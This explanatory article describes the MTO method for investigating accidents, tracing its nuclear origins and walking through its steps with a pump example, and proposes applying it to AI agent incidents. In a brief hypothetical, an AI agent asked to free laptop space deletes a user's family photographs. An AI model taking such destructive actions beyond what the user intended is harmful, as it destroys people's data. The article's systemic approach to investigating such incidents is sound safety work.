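# Investigating AI incidents with the MTO method: human, technical and organisational causes

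## What MTO means and why nuclear regulators adopted it

MTO stands for Man, Technology, Organisation. It is a Swedish view that the safety of a hazardous plant depends on its workers, their equipment, the organisation around them and how all of these interact. The view took shape after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when regulators began to doubt that they could judge a reactor's safety from its engineering alone. MTO is also the name of a procedure for investigating accidents that gives equal attention to human, technical and organisational causes. Swedish nuclear plants have used the procedure since the 1990s, and investigators in Norwegian offshore oil use it too.

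An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or other software. Agents sometimes do damage along the way, as in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who investigate such incidents now have to ask whether it is enough to say that the model misbehaved. That may well be true, but it leaves out who gave the agent its access, what tests it had passed, who was watching, and whether anyone had seen the same behaviour before. Nuclear investigators had a similar verdict, "operator error", and MTO grew largely out of their dissatisfaction with it.

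### Operator error and Three Mile Island

The dissatisfaction has a long history. The official report on the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British reactor site, traced the operators' errors to an almost complete lack of operating documents, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The physicist who had to carry out a delicate manoeuvre with the reactor had only a memo of less than a hundred words to guide him. Misleading instruments made the situation worse.

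The Three Mile Island accident changed policy. Schöbel, Silla and colleagues describe it in *Human and organizational factors in European nuclear safety* (2021). The plant's second reactor had been in commercial operation for three months when, in March 1979, a small disturbance in its secondary circuit, the loop that feeds steam to the turbine, raised the pressure in the reactor. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. The operators did not notice, and large amounts of cooling water escaped. They could have stopped the sequence before it became an accident.

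The inquiries looked beyond the stuck valve and the crew that missed it, and found that control room design, training, operating procedures and the use of earlier experience were all deficient. The neglect of earlier experience is the most telling. In 1977 a remarkably similar sequence had occurred at another American plant, Davis-Besse, but nobody had told the Three Mile Island operators about it or trained them for it. Many plants around the world already trained their operators on full-scale simulators, and a speaker at a NATO conference had already described the faults of American control rooms. Schöbel and colleagues call the accident astonishing because most of the recommendations that came out of it were not new. A different crew that morning would have had the same control room and procedures, and would not have known about Davis-Besse either.

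Operators do make mistakes, but an accident usually has several true causes, and somebody has to choose which of them to call *the* cause. Woods and colleagues wrote in 1994 that attributing error to someone is "fundamentally a social and psychological process and not an objective, technical one", a passage that Hollnagel and Speziali quote with approval in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008).

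Hollnagel and Speziali also show how much the Three Mile Island accident changed the methods that industry used to assess risk and investigate accidents. Most of the existing methods dated from the 1960s, and engineers had built them for machines. Fault trees, for example, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it, date from a 1961 study of the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. After Three Mile Island, methods began to include human factors. Organisational factors mostly came later, after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

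### How the Swedish regulator built up its expertise

Swedish policy considered human and organisational factors together from the start. The Three Mile Island accident led to a referendum on nuclear power, in which all three options assumed that Sweden would eventually close its 12 reactors, and to a government inquiry into reactor safety. *MTO A systems view of safety*, a set of slides by Dahlgren Persson from after the 2011 Fukushima accident, gives a first-hand account of what followed. She had joined the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), then the country's nuclear regulator, in 1984. She recalls that the inquiry called for a wider view of safety that would include human and organisational aspects, and recommended more resources for SKI, including four posts for "man-machine" issues. SKI had three such posts by 1984.

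When Dahlgren Persson arrived, she heard that "Human error is not a problem in Swedish plants!" The argument was that the plants were highly automated and designed to tolerate mistakes. The 30-minute rule also required automatic systems to handle the first half hour of a disturbance without the operators' help. This reasoning rested on the assumption that a properly designed plant is inherently safe. She answered that nobody can anticipate everything, so the search for ways to make a plant safer must continue.

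Figures from the same years fit her side of the argument better. In *Analysis of human performance problems at the Swedish nuclear power plants*, Bento (1988) reviewed all 165 scrams (rapid shutdowns of a reactor) and 1,318 event reports from the Swedish plants over five years. On average for 1983 to 1987, human performance problems had caused 39 per cent of the scrams and 27 per cent of the reported events. Bento saw no cause for alarm in the frequency or consequences of these problems. The most significant categories of cause were work organisation, failure to follow procedures, workplace ergonomics and human variability. A badly organised shift or a badly placed switch could therefore count as a human performance problem, although the remedy lies with managers and designers.

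SKI also took part in research. *Human Errors in Test and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plants* (Andersson and Liwång, 1985) is the final report of a joint Nordic project on mistakes in testing and maintenance. Liwång, one of its two editors, was on SKI's staff. Such mistakes matter because they can disable a safety system long before anyone needs it.

The term MTO arose when SKI wanted to hire another person and no professional title covered the job. Dahlgren Persson had come from research on the psychosocial work environment and its effects on health. Safety seemed to her as hard to define as health, when health means more than the absence of illness, and she thought about both in terms of a dynamic interplay between individuals, their tools and their organisation. So SKI asked for an expert on "the interplay between Man – Technology – Organization". She writes that the industry took to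 the acronym immediately because "man-machine" had a very bad reputation and the new term was neutral.

The industry took longer to accept the substance of MTO. When SKI licensed the reactors Oskarshamn 3 and Forsmark 3, it required an ergonomic evaluation of the new control rooms, and Oskarshamn responded by asking what ergonomics was. The industry strongly resisted when SKI wanted to try out inspection methods for organisational factors. SKI's director general set up a steering group of senior managers from the industry and the regulator, where the two sides could work out what MTO meant. Dahlgren Persson counts this group as one of the turning points.

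Her best evidence that the idea had been understood is a 1995 report. Oskarshamn 1 was starting up again after a major refurbishment, and the plant sent SKI an "Unusual Event Report", a type of notice that meant it needed SKI's permission to keep running. The report identified no single failure serious enough to report, so an investigator looking only for a broken component or a careless operator would have had nothing to record. Titled "Deviation from reported safety level", it attributed the deviation to several interacting factors, mainly organisational shortcomings. As Dahlgren Persson reads it, the plant had concluded that poor management had let its technical quality decline over time.

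This view has since become routine in Swedish supervision. *Man-Technology-Organisation*, a statement by the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SKI's successor), starts from the premise that no technical safety system can work without people and an organisation around it. The authority's inspectors read a plant's management documents, interview staff at every level, and check whether the work follows the plant's own procedures. Edland, who headed the authority's MTO section, writes in *A Systemic Approach to Safety from a Regulatory Perspective* that the section had 12 human factors specialists, who joined engineers in inspection teams.

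Edland contrasts two approaches to the human part in an accident. A "person approach" focuses on individuals' mistakes and aims remedies at the operators. The authority prefers a "systemic approach", which traces contributing factors through the whole system and aims remedies at situations and organisations. Part of her reasoning is that human error is inevitable and nobody can change people's basic nature, but an employer can change their working conditions.

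Explaining an incident by saying "the model misbehaved" applies the person approach to a model instead of an operator. Edland's argument applies only in part here, because developers can retrain a model, while employers can't change human nature. A fault in the model may therefore be worth fixing in its own right. The concern about surrounding conditions still applies, though. If a company retrains the model but leaves the access rights, testing and supervision as they were, the next fault in the model will occur under the same conditions.

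### The MTO concept and the MTO method

Swedish engineers use "MTO" to mean several things. In *The MTO Concept and Organisational Learning at Forsmark NPP, Sweden*, Andersson and Rollenhagen distinguish a set of analytical techniques, a specialist field with roots in psychology and human factors, and a general way of thinking about the whole system, which is the MTO concept. The MTO method is one of the techniques, the procedure for investigating events.

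The distinction matters because people can adopt the method without the concept. Dahlgren Persson complains that industry mostly took MTO to mean event analysis, and that many people saw even this as an analysis of persons, which is close to the opposite of what SKI had intended. Andersson and Rollenhagen, writing from inside the industry, also warn that a company under pressure from its regulator may comply without any real insight into what MTO is for. They credit the concept's good reception at Forsmark, which introduced it in 1988, to strong support from senior managers.

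The method has American roots. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety across its plants. INPO developed the Human Performance Enhancement System (HPES), which INPO staff in the 1980s called the Human Performance *Evaluation* System. According to *Managing Human Performance* (Bishop and LaRhette, 1987), a plant encouraged its workers to report their own errors and did not punish them for it. A specially trained coordinator at the plant then investigated and recommended ways to correct the conditions behind the error. The model for the trial programme, according to *The human performance evaluation system at Virginia Power*, was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an anonymous and non-punitive scheme that NASA had run for American aviation since 1975. By about 1989, 34 American and three foreign utilities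 had joined HPES voluntarily.

HPES combined several techniques, including charts of events and their causes, comparisons of what happened with what should have happened, and analyses of the safeguards that failed. The MTO method keeps these three, but whereas HPES concentrated on human performance, an MTO investigation has to give organisation and technology the same weight. Andersson and Rollenhagen report that HPES does not require analysts to look at higher levels of management, and that early versions of the MTO method also let them stop too soon. They suspect that some analysts felt uneasy when the causes they found involved their own managers.

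Sources differ slightly on the method's age. Andersson and Rollenhagen date root-cause analysis at Swedish plants to the mid-1980s, while SKI's foreword to Hollnagel and Speziali's study dates the industry's use of the MTO method to the 1990s. The plants most likely began with techniques close to HPES and settled on a Swedish version some years later. By 2000 the MTO concept had also begun to influence occupational and medical safety in Sweden. Rollenhagen (2000), who worked on nuclear safety for the state power company, did not think the concept's ideas were new. He credited it with "marketing" a system view of safety to people in their daily work at the plants. That claim concerns how they think and does not cover accident rates.

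### Basic terms

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a pan of oil catches fire in the shared kitchen of a block of flats.

A barrier is anything technical, human or administrative that is meant to stop a sequence of events or limit its harm. The smoke alarm in the kitchen is a barrier, and so is a house rule against leaving hot oil unattended. Andersson and Rollenhagen use the word only for things that catch a fault after it has occurred. They call things that help people avoid the fault, such as a cooking lesson, "supportive functions".

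A latent condition is a weakness that exists before the event and does harm only when something else triggers it. For example, a smoke alarm's battery can be flat for a year without harming anyone until cooking oil catches fire.

A root cause is an underlying cause whose removal would prevent the event and others like it. In the flats, it might be that the landlord has never made anyone responsible for checking the alarms. Giving someone that job would cover every alarm, while a new battery repairs only one. People disagree about where to stop looking, since one can always ask why the landlord neglected this. Andersson and Rollenhagen limit root causes to basic causes that the organisation itself is supposed to control. This means the organisation can act on the findings, but it leaves out suppliers and regulators, which is a serious omission when a company runs an AI agent that another company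 built.

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to free up space on her laptop. The agent lists her folders, decides which files look like duplicates and deletes them. The transcript, which is the record of that one run, contains her request, every command the agent issued, the computer's output, the agent's closing message and, if the company keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote between steps.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system in use causes harm or nearly does. If the agent deletes the woman's family photographs, that is an AI incident even if she finds a backup the next day. "In use" includes use inside the company that built the system, such as in testing or training, because several of the best-documented cases happened there.

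## How an MTO investigation is carried out

An MTO investigation begins with a written assignment from management and ends with a report that recommends changes. In between, a small team collects evidence and applies the three HPES techniques that MTO uses: an event-and-cause chart, a change analysis and a barrier analysis.

Full descriptions of the method are scarce. Sklet (2002), in *Methods for accident investigation*, notes that a comprehensive account was hard to obtain, although the Norwegian offshore industry had used the method widely. He refers readers to a US Department of Energy handbook for details of techniques that match the three analyses. Many of the practical steps around these analyses appear in *Recommended practice for investigations and inquiries into HSE incidents* (2020), a guide for Norwegian offshore companies by the industry group Working Together for Safety (HSE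 means health, safety and environment). The group also includes MTO among the methods in a companion guide, *Statistics and analysis of HSE incidents and data* (2020), which it renewed in March 2025.

The following invented example shows what each step of the investigation produces. A plant cools its process with water from pump A. Pump B is on standby and starts automatically if pump A stops. On a Monday, a technician closes the valve on pump B's inlet to replace a worn seal, and nobody reopens it. On Thursday night, pump A stops, pump B starts without water and is wrecked, and an operator has to shut the process down. Nobody is hurt, but the plant loses two days of production.

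### Mandate and team

Management first decides whether the event needs a full investigation. Working Together for Safety recommends grading an incident by the worst that could have happened under "slightly different circumstances". The plant lost only a pump, but the process could have overheated if the operator had missed the alarm, so management treats the event as serious. Frequent minor events can also justify an investigation.

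MTO is too much work for many events. SKI wrote in its foreword to the study by Hollnagel and Speziali that the method suits somewhat complex incidents and may be too time-consuming for simple ones. *Granskning etter hendelser* (Tinmannsvik and Kjellén, 2018), a Norwegian guide for the construction industry, describes three levels of effort. A supervisor and a safety representative look into every reported event, a group of specialists investigates the more serious ones, and an independent team investigates the rare events that caused or could have caused severe harm.

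The manager who orders the investigation, known as the client, signs a mandate that names the team, its deadlines and its questions. The offshore template asks for:

- the course of events
- the immediate causes, which triggered the incident, and the underlying causes, which made those triggers possible
- departures from the company's own rules
- barriers that failed, were missing or worked
- the quality of the emergency response
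- similar earlier incidents
- recommendations

Tinmannsvik and Kjellén add that the team should leave guilt out of its inquiry if it wants a broad picture of the causes.

The wording of the mandate can limit what the team investigates. A team that management has asked to examine "Monday's maintenance error" may never look at the staffing of the evening shift. The leader can agree changes to the mandate with the client, and the report has to include them.

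The offshore guide recommends a team with an experienced investigation leader, a specialist in the method, experts in the equipment or work involved, a human factors specialist, and a safety delegate who looks after the employees' interests. Suppliers and a lawyer may join. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén prefer a team of three to five people, and for the most serious events they prefer that nobody comes from the unit where the event happened. The plant in the example picks a leader from another site, a pump engineer, a human factors specialist and a safety delegate.

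### Evidence and interviews

The unit where the event happened cordons off the area, photographs it and secures anything that could disappear. It secures computer logs early because systems may overwrite or delete them. Offshore investigators use the mnemonic "4P" to remember what to survey: people, plant, places and procedures. They enter what they find in a time log, with one column for the event, one for the fact or document that supports it and one for open questions. They are not supposed to form hypotheses at this stage.

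At the plant, the team photographs the closed valve before anyone touches it. The team also copies the alarm log and collects the work order, the shift lists and the seal replacement procedure.

Interviews follow as soon as possible, since witnesses forget details and influence one another's memories. Witnesses may first write down what they saw on a form, which the team destroys after the interview. Working Together for Safety recommends a sequence called PEACE:

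1. **Planning:** the interviewers decide what they need to find out.
2. **Explain:** they tell the witness what the investigation is for.
3. **Account:** the witness describes the event without interruption, and specific questions come afterwards.
4. **Closure:** they end on a positive note and leave room for another talk.
5. **Evaluate:** they agree among themselves on what they have learned.

At least two investigators attend each witness interview, and they ask open questions that start with "what", "how" or "why". The witness may bring a safety delegate or union representative. Investigators should never base a conclusion on witness statements alone, and the report should include conflicting statements.

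In the example, the day technician says he expected the evening shift to open the valve. The evening technician says his colleague told him "the seal is done", which he took to mean the pump was ready. Both accounts can be true. The supervisor adds that the evening shift has had one technician instead of two since the spring.

### The event-and-cause chart

The team now turns the time log into a chart, often with sticky notes on a long sheet of brown paper. A single row of boxes shows the events from left to right, with the causes of each event placed beneath it. Working Together for Safety suggests starting with the incident and working back in time.

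According to Sklet, the Department of Energy's rules distinguish events from conditions. An event is something that happens, and the analyst describes it with one noun and one active verb, as in "crane strikes building", and includes a time if there is one. A condition is a state of affairs, such as fog in the area. This distinction stops analysts from writing "inadequate maintenance" in an event box.

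For the plant, the chart looks like this as a list:

1. **Monday 14:00: The day technician closes the inlet valve of pump B.**
   - The seal replacement requires it.
2. **Monday 17:45: The day technician fits the seal and hands the job over.**
   - He does not mention the valve.
   - The plant has no written handover for unfinished jobs.
3. **Monday 18:30: The evening technician signs the work order as complete.**
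   - He believes the valve is open.
   - One signature covers both the repair and the return to service.
   - No second technician is on shift to check the valve.
   - Management cut the evening crew without reviewing the checks that depended on it.
4. **Monday 18:40: The control room operator marks pump B as ready.**
   - The control panel does not show the valve's position.
   - The procedure does not require a test run after a seal change.
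5. **Thursday 03:10: Pump A stops.**
   - A relay fails.
6. **Thursday 03:10: Pump B starts and runs dry.**
   - The inlet valve is closed.
7. **Thursday 03:14: A low-flow switch stops pump B.**
   - The switch has a four-minute delay, and the pump is already ruined.
8. **Thursday 03:16: The operator shuts the process down.**
   - A high-temperature alarm alerts her.

The Department of Energy's handbook has a test for picking out the events that need closer study. The analyst works backwards and asks of each event whether the accident would still have happened without it. If it would have, the event is not significant. If it would not, the analyst asks whether the event was a normal activity with the expected result, in which case it is not significant either. Pump B would not have run dry if the day technician had never closed the valve, but closing it was correct and did what he intended,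 so that event stays on the chart but is not significant. The signature at 18:30 is significant because it had an unwanted consequence.

To find underlying causes, the team asks "why" several times. Some Norwegian investigators use "why x 4" as a rule of thumb for digging deep enough. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén warn that the answers depend more and more on the team's assessment as it moves towards the underlying causes. The course of events, the departures from normal work and the state of the barriers should all be matters of fact. For example, the work order shows that one technician signed alone, but to say that management should have reviewed the checks before it cut the crew, the team has to judge what good management would have done.

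### The change analysis

In the change analysis, the analyst compares each charted event with an accident-free version of the same work. On the MTO worksheet, the "normal" and "deviation" boxes are above the row of events. On the American worksheet, the analyst responds to five prompts (what, when, where, who and how), then assesses what difference each change made.

| Factor | Normal situation | Accident situation | Difference | Effect |
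|---|---|---|---|---|
| How: handover | Technicians discuss every open step | The day technician says "the seal is done" | Nobody mentions the valve | The evening technician assumes it is open |
| Who: valve check | A second technician checks the valve, as the procedure requires | One technician signs alone | No independent check | The valve stays closed |
| Who: evening crew | Two technicians, until the spring | One technician | Nobody available for the check | The check has lapsed on every evening job |

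The second row depends on what the team accepts as normal. Sklet describes the MTO comparison as one with earlier events or common practice, while Tinmannsvik and Kjellén also include departures from established procedures. The evening technician broke a rule in the written procedure, but he followed what had been common practice since the spring. A team that uses only the procedure may conclude that he needs a reminder, and one that uses only recent practice may miss that practice had changed.

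A related weakness, according to the American handbook, is that the comparison can miss the combined effect of small changes made years apart. Sklet passes on the remedy of using more than one baseline. In the example, the team compares Monday's job with the written procedure, last month's jobs and the same job a year earlier, and only the last comparison shows that the check used to work.

### The barrier analysis

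For the barrier analysis, the team goes along the chart and asks what could have stopped the sequence at each point. The American worksheet and the accompanying instructions put these questions to every barrier:

- What was its purpose?
- Was it in place?
- If it was in place, did anyone use it?
- Did it fail, and if so, why?
- How did that affect the accident?

The offshore guide sorts the answers into breached, missing and intact barriers. Intact barriers matter because they kept the event from becoming worse, and a company that doesn't know about them may remove them. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén use a finer scale: A for not relevant to the hazard, B for relevant but not implemented, C for implemented but not activated, D for activated but not working as intended, and E for activated and working.

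| Barrier | What happened | Why | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second technician checks the valve | Nobody did it | One technician on the shift | The valve stayed closed | C |
| Test run after repair | Never required for seal changes | The procedure omits it | The plant missed the fault for three days | B |
| Valve position light | Never fitted | The designers expected a manual check | The operator marked the pump as ready | B |
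| Low-flow switch | Stopped the pump too late | Four-minute delay | The pump was ruined | D |
| Temperature alarm and manual shutdown | Worked | – | The process did not overheat | E |

The offshore guide calls a breach of the company's own rules a nonconformity. The skipped valve check is both a breached barrier and a nonconformity, while the missing test run is a missing barrier but broke no rule. An auditor who looks only for broken rules would find the skipped check and overlook the missing test run, even though a test run would have caught the closed valve no matter who forgot it.

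Deciding what counts as a barrier takes judgement too. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén note that MTO defines barriers so broadly that they are hard to separate from other safety measures. One code in their own worked table is debatable. A front loader hit a trench worker who was standing in the danger zone, and they describe this as human error and a failed barrier, but code it B, which means that nobody had implemented the barrier. If the site had a rule against standing there, C would fit better.

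Working Together for Safety also cautions that analysts who concentrate on energy and barriers easily overlook organisational barriers, unless they keep asking why the human and technical ones failed. At the plant, asking why leads analysts from the skipped check to the smaller crew.

### The checklist of causes

The team then checks its causes against a list, to see whether it has overlooked a whole type. Sklet reproduces the ten headings of a checklist by Bento, whose figures on Swedish shutdowns appeared earlier:

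- organisation
- work organisation
- work practice
- management of work
- change procedures
- ergonomics and deficiencies in the technology
- communication
- instructions and procedures
- education and competence
- work environment

Each heading has its own list of more basic causes. Those under "work practice" include deviating from the work instruction, poor preparation or planning, lack of self-inspection, using the wrong equipment and using equipment incorrectly. In the valve case, the handover belongs under communication, the single signature under instructions, and the unreviewed staffing cut under change procedures or organisation.

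These headings do not divide neatly into people, technology and organisation. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén give another checklist that does:

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Human | Supervision, informal flow of information, knowledge and experience, norms, safety culture, personal circumstances |
| Technical | Workplace and interface design; access to equipment, its design and its reliability; physical hazards; materials and chemicals; physical working environment; protective equipment; safety equipment and systems |
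| Organisational | Organisation and staffing, planning, use of methods and tools, maintenance routines, training and exercises, risk assessments, internal audits, control of contractors and suppliers, rewards and sanctions, working hours and shifts, work procedures, safety instructions, first aid and emergency preparedness |

Supervision and safety culture count as human factors here, though many managers would call them organisational. Knowledge is a human factor and training an organisational one, so an analyst can record a technician's lack of training in either group. The closed valve can likewise be placed in any of the three groups. "He did not check" is a human cause, "the panel has no light" a technical one and "the shift had one technician" an organisational one, and all three statements are true. Comparing percentages of human, technical and organisational causes across companies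 is therefore of little use unless the companies assigned causes in the same way. For the plant's own purposes, including all three statements in the report matters more than how they are classified.

### Where to stop

The team could go on to ask why management cut the crew, and then why the owners demanded savings. The offshore guide says only to go back as far as necessary to include all relevant conditions that clearly influenced the incident, so the team has to decide where to stop. Sklet cites a firmer rule from the psychologist James Reason, who would stop at causes that nobody involved can control. Sklet observes that this point differs between parties. A company should trace causes to its own management systems, while a regulator or public commission should also ask whether the regulations were at fault.

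In practice, analysts often stop for less principled reasons. Svenson (2000), in *Accident Analysis and Barrier Function (AEB) Method*, a manual that SKI published, lists four informal criteria. Each could end the valve investigation early:

- **Information runs out.** Nobody kept minutes of the meeting about the evening crew.
- **A familiar explanation turns up.** "The technician forgot" sounds complete.
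- **An easy repair is available.** The plant orders a valve light and closes the case.
- **The trail enters a system the analyst does not know well.** The pump engineer leaves the failed relay to the electricians.

A later section covers experiments and interviews with investigators that show how much such habits affect the causes they report. A team can at least record why it stopped, so that readers can tell whether it had run out of leads or chose to stop while some remained.

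### Recommendations and follow-up

In the last step, according to Sklet, the team asks what could have prevented the sequence from continuing and what the organisation could have done earlier to prevent the accident. The team links each recommendation to a cause it has found. Working Together for Safety prioritises measures that make an incident less likely over those that limit the damage, and says each should be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound.

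For the plant, the team recommends that:

- the maintenance manager add a test run to the seal procedure within a month
- the work order have a separate signature for the position of each valve
- the plant schedule work on standby pumps for shifts with two technicians
- management review the safety checks that depend on a post before it cuts that post
- engineers shorten the delay on the low-flow switch

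The team lists the last measure after the others because it would only limit the damage. It leaves out "Remind technicians to be careful" because nobody could measure it and it would not change the evening shift. Some action can't wait for the report, so before leaving the site, the team asks the plant to check the inlet valves of all its standby pumps.

The people and units involved comment on a draft, and the team decides which comments to accept. The report keeps witnesses anonymous and records any disagreement within the team. The client then chooses which measures to carry out and must document why it rejects any of them. Nobody should close a measure merely by moving it to another list, such as next year's modification plan. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén cite a Dutch study by Drupsteen and colleagues (2013) which found that companies used, on average, only 8 per cent of what they could have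 learned from incidents. They lost 35 per cent of the potential through deficient investigations, and much of the rest while planning, carrying out and evaluating their measures.

### A Swedish method that charts only failures

Svenson, a psychologist at Stockholm University, designed the Accident Evolution and Barrier Function method (AEB) to record only errors, so its chart is narrower than MTO's. The analyst fills two parallel columns of boxes, one for human errors and one for technical errors, and joins them in a single chain. Each box may have only one arrow in and one arrow out. Between each error and the next, the analyst looks for a "barrier function" that could have broken the chain. At least two people do the analysis, a human factors specialist and an expert on the technical system.

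In the valve case, the AEB chain would start with the poor handover and continue through the evening technician's signature, the closed valve, the operator's mistaken "ready", the failure of pump A and the dry run of pump B. It would not include the day technician's closing of the valve, because that was correct. Svenson writes that beginners' most common mistake is to include correct events.

One of Svenson's examples is a 1983 accident at a hospital in Linköping, where a nurse unintentionally switched off the alarms on the dialysis equipment. The treatment liquid turned to almost clean water, and three of the 15 patients receiving treatment died. Svenson's chain of failures starts long before the nurse's action, with an incomplete specification for the equipment, and marks 19 places where a barrier could have helped.

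AEB also examines proposed repairs more closely than the MTO instructions do. For each barrier, Svenson asks what improvement the analysts suggest, how effective it would be, what it would cost to introduce and maintain, how likely the organisation is to introduce it and maintain it well, and whether it would help against other accidents. Judged by these questions, the test run in the example would do better than the valve light, which guards one valve and needs upkeep. An MTO team could use the questions without changing its chart.

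AEB gives a shorter and more focused analysis, and Svenson recommends it for checking analyses of the HPES type, which include MTO. However, AEB leaves out normal work. An MTO chart has room for the correct closing of the valve, the practice that had developed since the spring and the staffing decision behind the evening technician's signature. AEB includes the organisation as a possible barrier and in a separate review of the surrounding context. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén point out that MTO's extra detail soon makes the chart hard to follow when the events stretch over a long period. The chart's single row also shows less clearly who did what.

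The two methods also treat root causes differently. Svenson calls the search for *the* root cause of an accident "meaningless", because removing any one error from the chain would have prevented the accident. By that reasoning, the evening technician's signature and the failed relay were equally necessary for Thursday's accident. But he agrees that changes higher in an organisation usually have wider effects. A new relay would protect pump A, while reviewing safety checks before every staffing cut would also protect equipment not involved in the accident.

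## What MTO investigations found in nuclear power and offshore oil

Nuclear plants in Sweden and Finland and the offshore regulator in Norway have produced many records of real events. These contain useful information about causes but much less about whether recommendations worked, which limits how well they can test Svenson's claim that changes higher in an organisation have wider effects. Investigators also used different methods. Some carried out the three MTO analyses, while others only sorted causes into human, technical and organisational ones.

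### Swedish reactors, 1995 to 1999

Swedish nuclear plants report scrams and certain other events to the regulator. *Procedures as a Contributing Factor to Events* (Bento, 2002) used a database of those events in which the interplay of people, technology and organisation had played a part. Bento's own consultancy maintained the database, which codes each event by broad category, such as "Work organisation" or "Procedure", and by root cause, such as "Procedure not updated". After ten years of adjustments, it had 11 categories and almost 70 root causes. The great majority of events had two or more causes.

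The coders mostly applied the three-part view to reports the plants had already written. For some events, they drew on a full investigation by the plant or by outside specialists. At some plants, they discussed every event with the plant's experts, and at others they discussed only some events.

| 1995–1999, all 12 reactors | Scrams | Event reports |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 87 | about 2,000 |
| MTO-related | 42 | about 800 |
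| Deficient procedure contributed | 13 | 200 |

Deficient procedures contributed to 15 per cent of all scrams and 10 per cent of all event reports. "Procedure" covers every document that staff use to plan, do or check work, including work orders and flow charts. Problems with content, such as unclear wording or poor references to other documents, accounted for 70 per cent of the procedure-related event reports and 11 of the 13 procedure-related scrams. Missing procedures contributed to slightly more than one report per reactor in 1995 and to none in 1999.

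Bento also checked whether people ignore procedures because the procedures are bad. Staff had failed to follow a procedure in 85 of the event reports, and in almost 20 of these the procedure was also deficient. He found no general link between deficient procedures and failures to follow them. But in the cases where the procedure was deficient, an investigator who stopped at "he did not follow the procedure" would have left it in use.

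About 35 per cent of the procedure-related events affected more than one component. In the worst case, staff mistakenly closed eight valves during a routine test. The procedure's content and format were deficient, and the staff had not followed it. Such events matter because a nuclear plant relies on spare equipment, and one bad instruction can disable both the original and the spare.

The database normally leaves out faults that arose at a supplier, unless the plant's quality checks should have caught them. One reactor accounts for about 18 of the 87 scrams, having averaged 4.5 a year from 1996 to 1999. The number of event reports fell sharply in 1998. Bento thinks this was most probably because of how the plants interpreted a new regulation on what to report, so a drop in reports is poor evidence that a plant has become safer.

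Scrams are harder to overlook. There were 165 in the five years that Bento studied in the 1980s and 87 in these five. The figures don't show whether MTO contributed to the fall, since the plants also modernised equipment and rewrote much of their documentation after a 1992 event at the Barsebäck 2 reactor. The share of scrams with human or organisational causes was 39 per cent in the earlier study and 48 per cent in the later one, although the later category, "MTO-related", may well be wider than the earlier one, "human performance problem".

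### Forsmark and the two Finnish plants

The Forsmark plant changed its version of the MTO method because analysts had stopped too soon. Andersson and Rollenhagen describe a line across the event-and-cause chart, with direct causes below it and causes in safety management, organisational culture and internal control above it. If the space above the line is empty, the analyst can see that management has not been examined. Forsmark also took the question "Why was the event not prevented?" from ASSET, a review method of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

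Andersson and Rollenhagen value event analysis partly as training. They argue that people may learn about systems in a classroom but gain real insight by analysing events themselves. They therefore want ordinary staff to do much of the analysis, with help from human factors specialists. Forsmark also assesses its organisation every ten years, as part of a mandatory safety review, and before any reorganisation. Andersson and Rollenhagen write as insiders and give no figures on whether events became rarer.

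In 1998 and 1999, Kettunen and Laakso carried out an outside evaluation of incident analysis at Finland's nuclear regulator and both nuclear operators (*Evaluation of incident analysis practices in the Finnish nuclear power industry*, 1999). They interviewed staff, read internal instructions and reviewed a selection of event reports. One operator used MTO and the other used a modified version of HPES, the American forerunner of MTO.

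The Olkiluoto plant used MTO and had a comprehensive, well-written manual for it, but many staff found the procedure heavy and rather "displeasing". The plant completed few MTO reports, and some were late. Many recent reports lacked the event-and-cause chart, which shows how the causes fit together.

In 1998 Olkiluoto used ASSET to review 132 events from the previous five years and found that too many failures had recurred. Kettunen and Laakso thought that both plants were generally good at finding and repairing direct causes but did too little about the underlying ones. At Olkiluoto, several offices shared responsibility for investigations, and the group that reviewed operating experience had little authority to make other departments act. The recurrences may therefore be due as much to poor follow-up as to the method.

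The Loviisa plant, by contrast, had no precise written description of its HPES variant, and its root-cause reports did not name the method used. But one engineer was in charge of the whole process, and a senior safety meeting made sure that departments carried out the measures. Loviisa also recorded many small events. In 1998, fewer than 20 per cent of its internal event reports concerned events it had to report to the regulator.

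One Loviisa case shows what a weaker barrier analysis can miss. The plant had planned to service a pump's diesel engine while the reactor was shut down. Staff instead did the work while the reactor was running, which the rules did not allow, and the engine was out of service for 38 hours. The control room had earlier returned the equipment to operation although one of the shutdown jobs was unfinished.

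The plant's investigators found a related case in which staff had postponed a repair because they lacked a spare part. Staff later made the repair with the reactor running, under a permit meant for shutdowns and without a safety review. The investigators recommended that planners delete postponed work orders and write new ones, and that nobody issue a permit based on handwritten corrections. Kettunen and Laakso praised the plant's calculation of the added risk, which was small. They criticised the investigators for not thoroughly explaining why the checks had failed, and pointed to the MTO chart as a good way to explain it. Their standard for a good investigation was partly based on MTO, so their assessment is not independent evidence for the method.

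### How Norway's regulator investigates

Norwegian oil companies investigate most offshore incidents themselves. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, now called Havtil, investigates the most serious ones, about five to ten a year. Milch and Laumann write in *The influence of interorganizational factors on offshore incidents* that Havtil uses MTO analysis and publishes its reports two to three months later.

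When gas leaked on the Oseberg A platform in June 2013, the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway decided the same day to investigate, and its team left for the platform the next afternoon. Two members specialised in structural and process integrity, and the leader specialised in organisational safety. They interviewed staff on land and offshore, read Statoil's governing documents and its own investigation report, and checked the platform. The reports can also cover what went right. Havtil's *Investigation of an incident with personal injury and gas leak*, on a 2023 accident at the Statfjord B platform, has a chapter on the barriers that worked.

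Investigators can evidently follow the MTO procedure without giving human, technical and organisational causes equal attention. Milch and Laumann expected reports that used the method to have similar content, but found them "noticeably diverse". Some covered the three kinds of cause evenly, but many dealt only with technical or human causes and barely discussed the organisation. Several reports on well control incidents, in which a crew loses control of the pressure in a well, were largely technical. Milch and Laumann wonder whether the teams investigating these incidents had a wide enough range of skills.

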